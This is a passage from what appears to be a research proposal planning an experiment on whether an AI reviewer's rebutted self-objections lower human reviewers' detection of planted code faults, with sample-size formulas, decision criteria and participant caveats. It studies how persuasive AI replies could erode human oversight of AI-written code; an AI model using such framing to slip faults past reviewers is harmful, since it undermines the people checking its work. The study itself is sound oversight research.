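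$$n_k = n_1 \times \frac{1 + (k - 1)\rho}{k}$$

If ρ is 0.3, having each person review four faulty changes cuts the number of people needed per version from 610 to about 290, and having each person review eight cuts it to about 240. The number never drops below about 180, because extra reviews from the same people can't average out the differences between people.

The 0.16 here has to refer to a single review. Averaging over more items removes noise, so the same difference looks larger when measured in standard deviations. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, show this with an experiment on how fast people recognise words. The effect was 0.19 when they averaged each person's results over 20 words and 0.87 over 420. Anyone who used the larger figure to plan a study with 20 words would recruit far too few people.

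The code changes are a sample too. An answered objection might be reassuring in one review and raise suspicion in another. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare testing a single pair of messages to studying the difference between men and women by comparing one man with one woman. The standard error of the estimated difference therefore has two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2}{n} \times \frac{1 + (k - 1)\rho}{k} + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

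The first part shrinks with more reviewers. The second depends on the number of faulty changes in the pool (m) and how much the effect varies from one change to another (τ). The spread of results in persuasion research suggests a τ of very roughly 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.16 takes a standard error of at most about 0.057. The table shows what this requires when each person reviews four faulty changes.

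| Faulty changes in the pool | People needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | About 7,000 |
| 40 | About 560 |
| 80 | About 380 |

With 80 changes, using a stricter threshold to account for testing three claims raises the number of people needed per version from 380 to about 570. Recruiting 610 per version would cover that and a few dropouts.

The values of ρ and τ are guesses, so the researchers should run a pilot and then simulate the full experiment. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) explains how to do this, including how to work out the number of items. Recchia and colleagues also used simulation to plan their study of freelancers, in which the questions varied about three times as much as the people did. That is another reason to spend money on writing more code changes before recruiting more reviewers.

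### What would count for and against the worry

The researchers should commit to how they will interpret the results before collecting data. The worry would gain strong support if reviewers found fewer planted faults, opened the faulty file less often, and had a lower d' after a strong answered objection than after the supporting case alone. They would be missing faults because they had stopped looking in the right places. If they also rejected the critic's real criticisms more often, the answered objection would have made the mistake harder to correct.

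To dismiss the worry, the researchers would need to rule out a drop large enough to matter, such as six percentage points in the share of faults found. A difference that isn't statistically significant wouldn't be enough. With 610 people per version, the margin of error would be roughly four points, so a result close to zero would rule out a six-point drop. The worry would also weaken if answered objections led reviewers to approve more sound changes but no more faulty ones.

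Other results would be harder to interpret. If approvals rose for both faulty and sound changes while d' stayed the same, reviewers would have adopted a looser criterion for approval, and whether that is harmful depends on how serious a missed fault would be. If reviewers opened fewer files but found just as many faults, the answered objection might have saved them unnecessary work, or the faults might have been obvious without opening the files. If their resistance to the critic's valid and mistaken criticisms rose equally, they would have become more stubborn but no worse at telling the two apart.

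Self-objections could also make some reviewers less critical and others more critical, so that the average shows no effect. To check for this, the researchers should ask reviewers how much they trust the AI before the first review, then see whether those who already trusted it reacted differently.

Even a clear drop in checking wouldn't show that reviewers were being unreasonable, because in their usual work a good reply may be a sign of a good answer. The experiment removes any such link by attaching the same objection to sound and faulty changes.

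### Faults in half the changes, and paid participants

Few companies have an AI reviewer that is wrong half the time, so reviewers who notice several faults in eight changes may become warier than they would be at work. This could hide the effect of a reassuring reply. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. They found that people used the AI less after seeing more errors.

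The pay can at least encourage a realistic level of caution. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which in simplified form is:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

A reviewer should flag a change when what they have seen is at least β* times as likely in a faulty change as in a sound one. If half the changes are faulty and every correct verdict earns the same bonus, β* is 1. It is also 1 at a company where one change in ten is faulty and missing a fault costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

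Recruiting paid participants online is the only practical way to reach 3,050 people, but they differ from trained reviewers. They don't know the code, won't have to fix it if it breaks, and haven't spent months watching the same AI get things right. Like the students in the fault-tree experiment, they may also be worse than experts at allowing for what is missing. Recchia and colleagues warn that people on such platforms vary in commitment. Even in their better-paid study, at least one freelancer had someone else do the work, which the study allowed. Participants could also ask another AI to find the fault, so the researchers would need to record screens or provide a locked-down workspace.

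A smaller second experiment could use professional reviewers and only the two most important versions, the supporting case and the strong answered objection. With 100 reviewers per version and eight faulty changes per reviewer, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 under the same assumptions. It would miss an effect of the size persuasion research suggests, but it could show whether experienced reviewers are much more susceptible than the online participants. A company could run it inside its own review tool if the tool kept every planted fault from going live.
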